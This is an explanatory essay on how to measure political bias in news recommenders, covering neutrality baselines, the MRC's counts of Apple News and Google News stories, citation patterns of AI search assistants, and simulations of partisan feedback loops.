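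Giving the sides equal space gives individual articles unequal chances of appearing. In the 4/2/4 list, a story for side B has a 40 per cent chance of a place, while a story for side A has a chance of about 7 per cent. A journalist who writes for A could reasonably call that a bias. Somebody also has to decide what the sides are. If a third camp wants a different law, equal space for A and B leaves it with none, and if every idea is to have equal access, ten places are too few for eleven ideas. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that there is no single gold-standard measure of diversity, and warn that maximising an arbitrary one can fragment and polarise the news.

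### The reader as the baseline

A list of 1/1/8 has by far the largest ranking bias in the table, but its defenders would deny that it is biased, because they think a list should be compared with what its reader prefers. They would argue that readers know better than an engineer or an editor what they want from the news, and that a service that gives this reader four stories for side A has replaced the reader's politics with its own. How much moral weight a reader's choice deserves is a separate question, but the match between list and reader is simple to measure. Vrijenhoek and colleagues call this measure calibration, and compare the mix of categories in the reader's history with the mix in the list.

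The main objection is that clicks depend on what earlier lists showed, so a reader whose lists were full of stories favoring side B will appear to prefer side B.

Matching each reader also makes it unclear what "the recommender's" slant is. Suppose half the readers get 1/1/8 and the other half get 8/1/1. The output bias averaged over all readers is zero, so the company can truthfully report that its service shows no slant overall, but each reader sees a list with a slant of 0.7 in one direction or the other. A claim that a personalised service is unbiased therefore means little unless we know whether it applies to the average over all readers or to each list.

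### When one side fails the check more often

A recommender could also ignore the political sides and select stories on quality alone, so nobody would have to define the sides or count them. The argument for this is that people read the news to find out what is true, so the recommender should apply the same test of accuracy to every story and accept whatever political balance results.

In the example, 54 stories for side A, 27 in the centre and 5 for side B pass the check. The average slant of those 86 stories is (5 − 54) ÷ 86, or −0.57, so the check adds a ranking bias of −0.07. Side B's share of the pool falls from 10 per cent to about 6 per cent. The effect would be hard to notice in a single list of ten, because the shares round to six stories for side A, three in the centre and one for side B, the same split as matching the supply.

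The case for accepting this result is clearest where balance has misled people. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff's *Balance as Bias* (2004) examined coverage of global warming in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. In about 53 per cent of the sampled articles, journalists gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that natural changes alone could explain it, although climate scientists were nowhere near evenly divided. By following a professional norm of fairness, the newspapers gave readers a false picture of the science, an error now usually called false balance.

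Equal space has the same weakness in the example. The 4/2/4 list gives side B four places, and on average two of them go to stories that fail the check. The recommender could check stories before balancing the list, which would remove those failures and still give an output bias of zero, but it would then have only five stories to fill those four places.

The charge of false balance is strongest on questions that evidence can settle, such as whether humans are warming the climate. Evidence alone can't settle whether a carbon tax is fair to people who drive to work, so a story can give both answers equal space without misstating anything. Most political stories mix the two kinds of question.

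A rule that never mentions politics can have politically uneven results. Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in Misinformation Sharing Can Lead to Politically Asymmetric Sanctions*, followed 9,000 politically active Twitter users from the 2020 election. Accounts that had shared a pro-Trump hashtag were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended later as those that had shared a pro-Biden one. This difference alone doesn't show that the platform was biased, because the pro-Trump accounts had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites. A platform that punished misinformation without regard to party would also have suspended more of them. The study concerned penalties for users, but the same reasoning applies to a recommender that drops unreliable articles.

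Critics of such rules reply that the judges of quality have politics of their own. Checkers choose which claims to check and decide when a one-sided claim becomes a false one, and if most of them lean towards side A, they may be harder on side B without meaning to be. The result alone cannot rule this out. Suppose 90 per cent of side B's stories are accurate, but slanted checkers wrongly fail some of these, so that only half of side B's stories pass. The surviving pool is the same 54/27/5. Fair checkers would have left 54/27/9, which averages −0.5, so all of the −0.07 would come from the checkers' bias.

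To find out which is happening, a researcher needs raters with different politics. Mosleh and colleagues also used ratings of the news sites from politically balanced groups of ordinary people and from groups of only Republicans. By these ratings, the pro-Trump accounts still shared more from low-quality sites. This is strong evidence that liberal raters did not create the gap, at least for Twitter in 2020. But the ratings are of whole sites, and a site's reputation doesn't help much in deciding whether a particular article on a tax bill is misleading.

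Another way to avoid slanted judges is to use a signal of quality that doesn't require judging content. In *Political audience diversity and news reliability in algorithmic ranking*, Bhadani, Yamaya and colleagues (2020) propose the political mix of a site's audience. Using the browsing histories of 6,890 Americans who had placed themselves on a seven-point scale of partisanship, they calculated the variance in partisanship among each site's visitors. A site whose visitors all chose 7 has a variance of zero, and one whose visitors are split evenly between 1 and 7 has a variance of 9. They then compared these variances with reliability scores from NewsGuard, a company whose trained journalists rate news sites from 0 to 100.

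A site's popularity was almost unrelated to its reliability (a correlation of 0.03 with its number of visitors). Audience diversity was more strongly correlated with reliability, at 0.38 among sites whose visitors had the same average partisanship, or 0.22 when frequent visitors counted for more. Bhadani and colleagues then added audience diversity to a standard recommender that suggests sites popular with similar users. The new version recommended sites that were more reliable and was only slightly less accurate in predicting what people would visit. The test covered only sites that each person had visited, so it is uncertain how readers would respond to unfamiliar ones.

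This signal is neutral in form, but its results are also uneven. The least reliable sites were concentrated among sites with largely Republican audiences, and the link between diversity and reliability was much stronger for Republican-leaning sites than for Democratic-leaning ones.

The signal is also partly open to the objection about judges, because Bhadani and colleagues used NewsGuard's ratings to show that it works. If those ratings favoured Democrats, that probably wouldn't produce this pattern, since the comparison holds the average politics of the audience constant, but a preference for mainstream outlets over partisan ones might. The signal could also give low scores to outlets that serve a single community. A paper like the Chicago Defender, with a mainly Black and probably mostly Democratic readership, would have a low variance however careful its reporting was.

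### Neutrality by degrees

If every baseline is open to a serious objection, perhaps none is neutral. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue something close to this in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*. They write about chatbots, but most of their reasoning also applies to news lists.

They give several reasons. The ideal of neutrality favours values such as tolerance and civility over views that reject them. There is no neutral point between left and right, since a moderate view is a political position too. (A list of ten centre stories would have an output bias of zero, and would give every place to people who back neither side.) Doing nothing favours whichever side is already stronger, which is also the complaint against matching the supply. No one can confirm that a system has been neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and its makers' intentions are hidden. Finally,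 developers train these systems on human data and judgments, which may both be slanted.

These arguments show that no rule is neutral between all conceivable views. They are less convincing against a more modest claim, such as the claim that a 4/2/4 list gives A and B the same number of places. Fisher and colleagues partly concede this, accepting that some forms of neutrality may be possible for people who already share certain values, such as tolerance.

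They borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and describe eight ways for developers to approximate it. Four apply to a single answer: a system can refuse to respond, respond without addressing the question, present all reasonable viewpoints, or take a side and label the answer as biased. Three apply to a whole system: it can treat all users alike ("uniform neutrality") or mirror each user's politics ("reflective neutrality"), or its developers can publish its biases. The eighth relies on many systems with different slants, so that people can choose or compare. The name "reflective neutrality" is unfortunate, because McQuail and van Cuilenburg use "reflection" to mean mirroring society rather than one person.

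It makes little sense to call a ranking closer to neutral without saying which kind of neutrality it is closer to, because a step towards uniform neutrality is a step away from reflective neutrality. Aftenposten's old ranking, which gave every reader the same order, is an example of uniform neutrality, and the 1/1/8 list is an example of reflective neutrality.

Fisher and colleagues deal with this by listing what each method gives up. In their assessment, uniform neutrality is fair to all viewpoints but limits users' control over what they see, and reflective neutrality does the reverse. Presenting all reasonable viewpoints is fair and leaves users in control, but it can overload them and make weak positions look as credible as strong ones. The list helps someone choosing a baseline but leaves the choice to them.

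### Letting both sides judge

Jonathan Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, would leave the choice to the people on each side of the dispute. In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) proposes that a system asked about a controversial topic should give the answer with "maximum equal approval". When surveyed, as many people as possible on each side should say that the answer represents their view fairly among others, even if it isn't the answer they wanted, and the percentage who say so should be the same on every side. Stray describes the idea as a numerical version of Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy. It assumes that people with different opinions deserve equal respect, not that their opinions are equally good.

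*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a procedure. The procedure first discards any option if another has at least as much approval from both sides and more from at least one. From the remaining options, which economists call the Pareto frontier, it then chooses the one with the smallest gap in approval between the sides.

Here is how it might work for four of the lists in the example, with invented approval figures:

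| List (A / centre / B) | Approval on side A | Approval on side B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 / 3 / 1 | 75% | 30% | 45 |
| 4 / 2 / 4 | 55% | 60% | 5 |
| 3 / 4 / 3 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 1 / 1 / 8 | 20% | 80% | 60 |

The 3/4/3 list has no gap, but it drops out because both sides prefer 4/2/4. Of the other three, 4/2/4 has the smallest gap, so the procedure selects it. Without the first step, it could select a list that everyone dislikes equally.

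Stray and colleagues tested the idea on answers from language models. They chose 20 disputed American policy issues and took 200 questions about them from Reddit posts, some neutral and some heated. They generated eight answers to each question, and 7,434 people rated four answers each, without knowing which model had written them or how. The main results use people's agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response", converted to a scale from 0 to 1. This measure is looser than the one Stray first proposed, although ratings of fairness and inclusion followed much the same pattern.

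One of the eight answers gave a short paragraph to each side and closed by acknowledging reasonable disagreement. Its average approval was 0.68 among people on the more conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the more liberal side. An answer written from the conservative side scored 0.74 among conservatives and 0.48 among liberals, and one written from the liberal side scored 0.47 and 0.75. People therefore rated the balanced answer only about 0.06 lower than the answer written from their own side. The balanced answer had the smallest gap on the frontier for 12 of the 20 issues.

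Balanced answers did worse on some issues than they did on average. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 per cent lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side. On moving police funding to social services, liberals' approval was 14 per cent lower. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to disapproval of including the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin."

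The plainest objection is that users' approval of something doesn't make it true. Andrew Hall, a political economist who has run similar surveys, warns in an article from Stanford's business school that what users see as neutral may be factually wrong, and that they may not see what is factually correct as neutral. Stray and colleagues expect the procedure to encourage accuracy, because each side would mark down weak versions of its own case and misleading versions of its opponents' case. Their experiment didn't test this hypothesis. It covered questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, and left out questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing.

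Someone also has to decide who counts as a side under the rule. Stray would include a view if many people hold it or if it has consequences for many people, and he would give flat-earthers a hearing mainly when the person asking is one. Stray and colleagues suggest a statistical method for choosing the sides. If there is room for four positions, any like-minded group that makes up at least a quarter of the population is guaranteed representation. They say explicitly that this represents people rather than ideas. But a false belief held by a quarter of the population would then get a place too, which selection on quality is meant to prevent.

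Others object that treating unequal sides equally preserves the existing balance of power. Stray and colleagues answer that the rule already favours minorities, because it gives a small group as much say as a large one. They add that the sides often disagree about which is more powerful, and that openly favouring one would drive the other to a different source of information.

A less obvious problem arises if one side distrusts news recommenders in general. Suppose people on side B approve of every list half as often as before. The figures for the first, second and fourth lists become 75 and 15, 55 and 30, and 20 and 40. The fourth list, 1/1/8, now has the smallest gap, so side B gets eight of the ten places because of its general distrust. An organised campaign to disapprove of everything would have the same effect. Stray and colleagues also consider comparing lists by the approval of whichever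 side likes each one less, and choosing the list where that approval is highest. That rule would still choose 4/2/4. In their experiment the two rules usually chose the same answer, because the sides approved of the balanced answer almost equally.

A news list is harder to judge than the single answers of a few paragraphs discussed so far. Its stories come from different outlets and aren't written to answer each other, and most readers will open only a few. The list may also change every few minutes, which leaves no time for a survey, so a recommender would have to predict what each side would say. Stray thinks language models could learn to do this with enough survey data. Someone would then have to check whether the predictions were equally accurate for both sides.

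## Are Apple News and Google News biased?

In February 2026 Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote to Apple about reports that Apple News promotes left-wing outlets and suppresses conservative ones. He warned that the company might be deceiving consumers, as Oremus explains in *Trump's campaign against 'left-wing' media finds a new target* (2026). His evidence came from the Media Research Center (MRC), a conservative group that campaigns against what it sees as liberal bias in the media and censorship by technology companies. The MRC examined 620 stories that Apple News featured in January and counted 440 from left-leaning outlets, 180 from centrist outlets and none from right-leaning ones.

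By November the MRC had a full year of data. In *60 to 1*, Moon (2026) reports that 4,832 of the 6,849 Apple News stories from rated outlets came from the left and 81 from the right. For Google News, 4,283 of 6,317 came from the left and 239 from the right. The MRC's president, David Bozell, then asked the FTC to investigate Apple further, according to *MRC President David Bozell Urges FTC Chairman to Investigate Apple News* (Cornelio, 2026). In *Right-wing think tank again wrongly wants Apple News punished for bias* (2026), published on 2 December, the technology website AppleInsider blamed the MRC's research methods for the imbalance.

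On the scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right), Apple's average is −0.69 and Google's is −0.64. Their ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning stories differ much more. Apple's ratio, the one in Moon's title, is more than three times Google's 18 to 1, mainly because Apple had so few right-leaning stories. About 190 more of them over the year, or roughly one every two days, would have given Apple the same ratio as Google.

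### The morning sample

MRC researchers open Apple News each morning and record the top 20 stories from outlets that AllSides rates. In January, they did this at about 10 a.m. Eastern time until the 12th and at 8:30 a.m. after that, according to Fox Business' *Apple News boosts left-leaning news outlets, shuts out conservative sources*. AppleInsider had earlier objected that the count's morning check misses whatever Apple features later, and mentioned a Fox News story it had seen in the featured section after about 5 p.m.

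Bandy and Diakopoulos (2019), in *Auditing News Curation Systems*, used a simulated iPhone to record Apple News around the clock from 9 March to 9 May 2019. About 20 different stories passed through the five places in Top Stories each day, so a single check would have missed about three-quarters of them. New stories tended to arrive at set times, such as 2 p.m. and 7 p.m. But the timing can explain the MRC's result only if Apple's editors favour right-leaning outlets later in the day. AppleInsider says that Top Stories did include some right-leaning outlets during January, and that Fox News appears regularly in Apple's newsletter, but it gives no counts.

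It is also not entirely clear which parts of the app the MRC sampled. In October 2025, before the MRC began publishing its counts, AllSides recorded the Top Stories and Trending Stories sections at 10 a.m. every day for two weeks (Weinzierl and Mastrine, 2025, *Apple News Bias Analysis, 2025*). Together the two sections held about 12 stories a day, so the MRC's 20 may include stories from other parts of the app, some of which Apple personalises.

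The AllSides results are close to the MRC's. Of 82 Top Stories, 54 per cent came from the left, 35 per cent from the centre and none from the right, with the rest from unrated outlets. Of 84 Trending Stories, 46 per cent came from the left, 12 per cent from the centre and 5 per cent from the right. AllSides found similar results in 2023. This similarity makes it unlikely that the MRC's results came from a poorly chosen sample, although both groups looked at the stories in the morning and used the same outlet ratings.

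### Editors and software

Apple's editors choose the Top Stories. Bandy and Diakopoulos note that in 2018 the editors were selecting five from 100 to 200 pitches a day. Bandy and Diakopoulos say an algorithm chooses Trending Stories, but Weinzierl and Mastrine understand Apple to say that editors pick those too. Either Apple has changed the section or one of the accounts is wrong.

Bandy and Diakopoulos tested whether Trending Stories differed between readers by paying people to take screenshots at the same moment and comparing them with the simulated phone, which had no reading history. In 83 usable screenshots, every headline matched the phone's current list or the one just before it. Moving a simulated phone to all 50 state capitals made no difference either. Tani (2026), in *Apple News' political honeymoon is over as MAGA ratchets up the pressure*, objects to the MRC's count, arguing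 that Apple News looks different to each user. The app as a whole does differ between users, but the sections at the top apparently do not.

Bandy and Diakopoulos also compared how evenly editors and the algorithm spread their choices across outlets. The three most common sources supplied 24 per cent of the 1,268 Top Stories, which editors chose, and 45 per cent of the 3,144 Trending Stories, which the algorithm chose. Normalised entropy, which is higher when stories are spread more evenly across outlets, was 0.78 for the editors and 0.69 for the algorithm. The editors chose more news about policy and foreign affairs, and the algorithm chose more about celebrities.

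None of this measured slant, since an editor can draw on dozens of outlets, and divide the slots fairly evenly among them, without including any from one side. In the AllSides audit six years later, the editors' section had no right-leaning outlets, while Trending Stories had a few.

### What the labels can show

Both groups counted outlets instead of scoring articles, which matters because many of the featured stories have little to do with politics. During the AllSides audit, Apple's Top Stories included a report on each of the six Nobel prizes. Five came from outlets that AllSides rates Lean Left, so the physics prize announcement counted as a left-leaning story.

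Tani and AppleInsider both object that the MRC put the Wall Street Journal in the centre even though its opinion pages lean right. AllSides rates the paper's news and opinion separately, and the Journal articles in the AllSides audit were news. The label doesn't change the overall picture much. Apple featured 54 Journal stories in January, and counting them all as right-leaning would make the tally 440 to 54, or about eight to one.

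The January total also included 30 stories from The Athletic, a sports site that the New York Times owns, and 27 items that Apple made itself, mostly links to its podcast. Removing all 57 would change the left's share from 71 per cent to between 68 and 78 per cent, depending on how the MRC classed them, and would leave the number of stories from the right at zero.

### Compared with the available stories

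The counts describe the output bias, but not how much of it the ranking added, because the MRC did not measure the supply.

Apple's editors feature only articles that publishers send them in Apple's own format. AppleInsider points out that Breitbart and The Gateway Pundit, two of the outlets that the MRC looked for, do not publish on Apple News. Some left-leaning articles are also missing because the New York Times withdrew in 2020.

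But Apple has some control over who takes part. According to Tani, the Daily Mail complained to British regulators that Apple had "arbitrarily" kept it out of the UK service several times since 2022, and Apple then reversed its decision. The Washington Times (2026) quotes Bozell complaining that Apple's paid subscription package includes the Daily Beast but not the Daily Wire or the Daily Caller. If Apple has helped to narrow the pool, it could still be biased even when its list matches the pool.

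Apple's editors also had right-leaning articles to choose from. In a statement to Fox Business, the company listed Fox News, the Washington Examiner and the New York Post among more than 3,000 publications in the app. According to NewsBusters' *Apple News Was Most Radical of Big Four News Apps in March*, published on the MRC's own website, Apple News ran five right-leaning stories that month, Google News 12, Microsoft's MSN 58 and Yahoo News 70. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the four apps have different agreements with publishers. Even so, a shortage of right-leaning journalism in America probably doesn't explain a gap that large.

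In an earlier audit of Google, described in the Columbia Journalism Review, researchers compared the supply of news with Google's output by running the same queries through GDELT, a large database of news articles, and Google's Top Stories box, which appears above search results. GDELT had 2.2 articles from left-leaning sources for every one from the right, and Top Stories had 3.2. On a scale from −1 (all left) to +1 (all right), excluding sources in between, the supply bias was −0.38 and the output bias was −0.52. Google's ranking therefore added about −0.15, and more than two-thirds of the slant was already in the supply.

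Those ratios are not comparable with the MRC's 18 to 1 because the audit sorted sources by the politics of the people who shared them on Facebook, and it covered a box in Google Search, not the Google News app. The audit suggests that part of the imbalance the MRC counts comes from the supply of articles, but it doesn't show how large that part is today.

### Compared with what Americans read

The MRC's best reply to the argument about supply is a comparison with popular news sites. NewsBusters' *92 to 16* (2026) starts from the trade magazine Press Gazette's list of the 50 most-visited US news websites. After dropping aggregators and unrated sites, the researchers had 25 left-leaning outlets, eight in the centre and six on the right. They checked which of these were among the 50 outlets that Apple News, Google News, MSN and Yahoo News promoted most in April. The apps' list included 23 of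 the 25 on the left, six of the eight in the centre and one of the six on the right, Fox News. The five right-leaning outlets missing from it were the New York Post, the Daily Mail, Breitbart, The Gateway Pundit and Newsmax.

This counters the suggestion that the apps leave out right-leaning outlets because nobody reads them. But popular news on the same list also leans left by AllSides' ratings. The table shows how far, and includes two aggregators for comparison. AllSides' *NewsBreak Bias Analysis, 2025* covers the national headlines on NewsBreak, an app that mainly carries local news, and AllSides has published figures for its own feed, which it designs to be balanced. The percentages exclude unrated outlets.

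| What is counted | Left | Centre | Right | Average slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple News stories, 12 months | 71% | 28% | 1% | −0.69 |
| Google News stories, 12 months | 68% | 28% | 4% | −0.64 |
| Most-visited news sites, April 2026 | 64% | 21% | 15% | −0.49 |
| NewsBreak stories, December 2025 | 67% | 9% | 24% | −0.44 |
| AllSides' own feed, first half of 2025 | 36% | 30% | 34% | −0.02 |

The left's share on Apple News is only seven points above its share of popular sites, while the right's share is 14 points below. If popularity is the baseline, the large number of left-leaning stories is mostly expected, but the small number of right-leaning stories is unusual.

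The comparison has weaknesses. It counts each site once, however many people visit it. It includes only six right-leaning outlets, two of which don't publish on Apple News. A site's popularity also depends partly on promotion. The MRC itself argues that the apps send traffic to left-leaning sites, which would make the baseline lean further left than what readers choose on their own.

### Equal or proportionate space

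If each side should get equal space, both apps are plainly slanted to the left. The same is true if the news should mirror the population, since American voters divide almost evenly between the two main parties. A White House page takes roughly this position when it says that aggregators have a responsibility to "proportionately feature all kinds of news". (It also says that Apple promoted 620 left-leaning stories in January, when the MRC counted 440.)

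Most criticism of Apple assumes one of these two baselines without arguing for it. AllSides is more careful. Weinzierl and Mastrine say that their audit only describes what Apple News shows, and that whether the app should offer a broader range of views is a "philosophical or ethical question". Mastrine has been less reserved in interviews, telling Fox Business that Americans who rely on these companies "are not getting a balanced view".

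AllSides has also followed Google News for several years. *Google News Bias Analysis, 2025* (Weinzierl and Mastrine, 2025) found that 73 per cent of 218 articles came from outlets on the left, 25 per cent from the centre and 1 per cent from the right. The left's share had been 61 per cent in 2022, 63 per cent in 2023 and 66 per cent in 2024. Some of the rise may have occurred because AllSides rated more outlets over time, leaving fewer articles unrated. The articles are also not independent, because Google groups reports of the same event. On the first day of the audit, four of Google News's ten top stories were about the death sentence for Bangladesh's former prime minister.

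### Compared on reliability

Apple says that its editors vet Top Stories for "quality and accuracy", which suggests a different baseline, reliability. In *Apple & Google News Feature Outlets Favored by Ad Fontes, NewsGuard Ratings*, published by the MRC, Moon (2026) reports that both apps feature outlets that two ratings companies score highly, which fits that baseline. She presents this as a sign that the apps aren't balanced. Someone who thinks a recommender should select for reliability would see the same finding as a defence of the apps, if the ratings are fair to both sides.

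The Economist tested Google against this kind of baseline in 2019. Its journalists searched for 31 terms for each day of 2018, using a browser with no history, and collected about 175,000 links from Google's news results. They built a statistical model that predicted each site's share of the links from its audience size and measures of its accuracy and trustworthiness. If a site had received more links than predicted, that would have suggested favouritism.

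MSPoweruser's *A survey for Google's News bias revealed bias* quotes the result. Centre-left sites such as the New York Times got the most links, but only about as many as the model predicted. Fox News did better than predicted. Most far-right sites, and the far-left site Daily Kos, got few links because they had poor trust scores. This is good evidence that Google was not penalising conservative outlets for their politics in 2018, but it assumes that the trust measures are politically fair and that audience size is independent of Google, which sends many sites their readers.

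Nobody seems to have run such a test on Apple News, but the list of popular sites allows a rough check. Suppose every left-leaning and centrist outlet on the list passed a reliability test, but only one of the six right-leaning outlets did. Right-leaning outlets would still make up 3 per cent of those that passed, compared with 1 per cent of Apple's stories. Reliability could explain much of the gap only if the test rejected nearly all right-leaning outlets, or if the ones that passed published few stories that Apple wanted.

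### Compared with the reader's taste

Apple's statement to Fox Business added that users can tailor the app by following or blocking publications. This is a weak reply to the MRC because blocking has no effect in Top Stories. AppleInsider mentions a setting that limits the main page to publications the reader follows, but that setting also removes everything the editors have chosen.

The same list for everyone cannot match the tastes of both liberals and conservatives. By this baseline, Top Stories may suit a reader who likes the Washington Post but will look biased to one who prefers Fox News. The personalised parts of the app might make up for that, but Apple restricts access to data on what people see and read there, so outsiders can't tell whether they do.

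Google News has a similar record. Researchers writing in The Conversation collected the stories that Google News recommended to liberals and conservatives, and found them very similar. Five outlets, the New York Times, CNN, Politico, the Washington Post and HuffPost, supplied 49 per cent of the stories. Google favours sites that do original reporting, publish a lot, respond quickly and have large staffs. None of these criteria is explicitly political, but they put small partisan outlets, including many on the right, at a disadvantage.

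### Which accusations hold up

Two groups separately found that Apple News and Google News feature far more stories from left-leaning outlets than from right-leaning ones, and the finding holds despite the objections about the Wall Street Journal and The Athletic. The claim that Apple "shut out" the right is nearly accurate for the morning stories the MRC checked over the winter, when it found none from right-leaning outlets for 99 days. It isn't accurate for the whole app, where readers can follow Fox News or National Review. After the count drew attention, the number of stories from right-leaning outlets rose slightly, to eight of 530 in February, according to NewsBusters' *Apple News After Viral MRC Study, Ups Right-Leaning Outlets Inclusion*.

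Suppression is harder to establish because it concerns motive. Editors could produce these figures by trying to hide conservative views or by preferring large newsrooms with many reporters. The contrast with MSN and Yahoo makes it likely that Apple's choices contribute to the imbalance, whatever the reason for them.

The counts cannot support the further claim that readers are getting "a steady stream of leftist narratives", which the MRC's Dan Schneider made to the New York Post, because testing it would require scoring the articles. The MRC instead quotes headlines it considers hostile to Donald Trump. One of its examples from Apple News comes from the Wall Street Journal, which counts as a centrist outlet, and describes a vote by the Republican-led House to rebuke him over Haitian immigrants.

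Senator Marsha Blackburn (2026) asked Apple for some of the missing information, including the political mix of the outlets it had featured over the past year and the roles of editors and algorithms. But outsiders can already count what Apple features. To calculate the ranking bias, they would also need the stories its editors considered and rejected.

### The sources that AI assistants cite

People also get news from AI assistants that search the web and cite sources. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, Kai-Cheng Yang (2025) studied about 65,000 answers by models from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google, taken from a website where people compare assistants. The answers contained more than 366,000 citations, 9 per cent of them to news sources. The news citations went mostly to a few outlets and leaned clearly to the left, though the assistants rarely cited outlets with low credibility.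 Neither the slant nor the quality of the cited news made much difference to which answers people preferred.

The pattern resembles the one on Apple News and Google News, and the same baselines apply. It is even harder to establish which articles are available to AI assistants, because publishers can block AI companies from reading their sites or sell them access. A citation is also weaker evidence of bias than a place on a news page, because an assistant may cite a Fox News article for a date, for an argument or as an example of a claim it then rejects, and a count of outlets doesn't distinguish between these uses.

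## What happens when a recommender learns from partisan clicks?

Unlike Apple's Top Stories, which are the same for everyone, a personalised recommender changes its list in response to a reader's clicks, then learns from what the reader does with the new list. If the clicks favour one political side, each list can lean a little further towards that side than the last. Pariser's filter bubble depends on this feedback loop. Simulations easily produce this narrowing of what readers see, but studies of real news services have mostly found less of it than the simulations suggest.

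### Left on health care, right on taxes

Suppose a reader clicks on 70 per cent of the left-leaning articles they see about health care and 30 per cent of the right-leaning ones. On taxes, the percentages are reversed. A tax bill is in the news, so the first list of 100 articles has 80 about taxes and 20 about health care. Half of the articles on each topic lean left and half lean right.

A reader clicks on 28 right-leaning and 12 left-leaning articles about taxes, and on 3 right-leaning and 7 left-leaning articles about health care. A simple model gives each article one score for its topic and another for its partisan wording, and adds them up. The reader clicked on half the articles on each topic, so the model gives both topics the same score. Right-leaning articles got 31 of the 50 clicks, so the model predicts that the reader will prefer right-leaning articles on both topics. That is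 wrong for health care, but the tax articles affect the wording score more because the list had four times as many of them.

Suppose each new list keeps the same mix of topics but matches its proportions of left- and right-leaning articles to those in the reader's latest clicks. The ratio of right-leaning to left-leaning articles then grows by a factor of 31 ÷ 19, or about 1.6, with each new list.

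| List | Right-leaning articles | Left-leaning articles on health care | Clicks on health care | All clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Third | 73 | 5 | 8 | 55 |
| Fifth | 88 | 2 | 7 | 59 |

The total number of clicks rises, so the company would probably think its recommender was improving, even though a list that matched both of the reader's preferences would have got 70 clicks. But clicks on health care fall from 10 to 7 out of 20. If the model can also change the mix of topics, it may respond by showing less health care, even though the reader is still interested in the topic and only dislikes the slant of the articles on offer.

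A better model would divide the clicks by the number of articles shown. It would get the same rates every time, 62 per cent for the right and 38 per cent for the left, so its mistake would not grow. But by the fifth list it would have only two left-leaning articles on health care that could reveal the mistake. If it showed only the highest-scoring articles, it would have none, and inverse propensity scoring would have nothing to reweight.

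### Nine kinds of simulated reader

The percentages in this example are close to those of a simulated reader in Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2021), *The Interaction between Political Typology and Filter Bubbles in News Recommendation Algorithms*. The study used surveys in which Pew sorted Americans into nine political types, from "solid liberals" to "core conservatives". This reader belongs to the "devout and diverse", who lean right on most issues but left on race, welfare and health care. They make up 8 per cent of the public, according to the Pew figures that Earl and colleagues quote.

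Liu and colleagues created 100 simulated users of each type. Each user had a table of 70 probabilities of clicking on an article, one for each combination of 14 topics and five AllSides scores. The articles came from the balanced set of 40,000, from 41 outlets, that Earl and colleagues later used. A recommender learned from a user's reactions to 700 articles, then recommended 1,000 more, updating its model after each.

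The researchers tested two common methods, one that learns from the words in articles and one that uses matrix factorisation. They compared each method with an "oracle" that had access to every user's true click probabilities, to separate the recommender's errors from the users' tastes. They adjusted the oracle to match the method's click rate, then looked at how the recommended articles differed.

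The word-based method showed "country-first conservatives" 113 more immigration articles from the most conservative outlets than the oracle did. Liu and colleagues attribute this to word choice. Right-leaning articles use "illegal" and "alien" where left-leaning ones use "undocumented", so the model quickly learns a user's preference on immigration and then recommends too many articles that match it. Matrix factorisation instead showed these users too few hard-line articles on immigration, because it grouped them with more typical conservatives, who were less interested in such articles.

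Both methods gave the devout and diverse too few left-leaning articles on the issues where they lean left. Matrix factorisation again treated them as typical conservatives. The word-based method went wrong because some words appear in more than one debate. For example, "socialist" is a sign of a right-leaning article on both taxes and welfare, so a user who clicked on right-leaning articles about taxes started to get them about welfare too.

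The oracle didn't have this homogenising effect, which suggests that the recommenders' mistakes cause it and that a better model could avoid it. But a better model would not necessarily make lists more diverse. When Liu and colleagues had the oracle maximise click rate, it achieved a higher rate than either method by recommending even more extreme and uniform articles. Users with strong views were the easiest to please. Country-first conservatives clicked on more than 60 per cent of what the two methods showed them, and the average slant of their lists was nearly +1 on the scale from −2 to +2. Because such readers click on a narrow range of articles, a perfect model of them would give them a narrower list.

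Earl and colleagues infer that a company has an incentive to make its readers more extreme, since extreme readers click more. The simulation can't test whether recommenders make readers more extreme, because its users' preferences never change.

### From one topic to another

In follow-up work, Shivaram and colleagues measured how far a slant learned on one topic spreads to another. They sorted 100,000 articles from the same collection into topics and picked 45 pairs of topics. For each pair, they simulated a user who wanted liberal articles on one topic and conservative articles on the other. Ninety per cent of the training articles came from the first topic and 10 per cent from the second, as might happen when a new issue enters the news.

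A standard neural network then correctly predicted the user's reactions to 68 per cent of articles on the first topic but only 50 per cent on the second, no better than chance. When the researchers trained a separate model for each topic, accuracy on the second was 60 per cent, so including articles on the first topic had lowered it by about 10 percentage points. Another network, built specifically for news recommendation, scored 45 per cent on the second topic.

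The experiment is a hard test by design. Few real readers hold exactly opposite preferences on two topics, and even the separate models had little training data, often fewer than 100 articles on the second topic. The result is most relevant to readers who have not yet formed a view on a new issue, because the recommender will tend to show them articles from the side they preferred before.

Both simulations assume much of what they might seem to prove, because their users react only to an article's topic and slant, which builds in selective exposure. Real people also click on a story because it is important, at the top of the page or about their town, and they get news from other places. The simulations also had no editors, used balanced pools of articles and relied on outlet labels. They are good evidence that the loop can work and that readers with mixed views are most exposed to its errors.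 They don't show how much narrowing happens on a real service, and Shivaram and colleagues call for experiments with real users to measure it.

### What real news services show

*Do not blame it on the algorithm* (Möller, Trilling and colleagues, 2018) was one of the first studies to use a real newspaper's data. It simulated what several kinds of recommender would have shown to 500 users of a large Dutch newspaper, from a set of 21,973 articles. All of them produced lists about as diverse as those of the newspaper's editors, and using readers' histories even increased the range of topics. But Möller and colleagues say they did not study viewpoint diversity, and all the articles came from one newspaper, so their result doesn't rule out the problem in the example, where the slant changes while the mix of topics stays the same.

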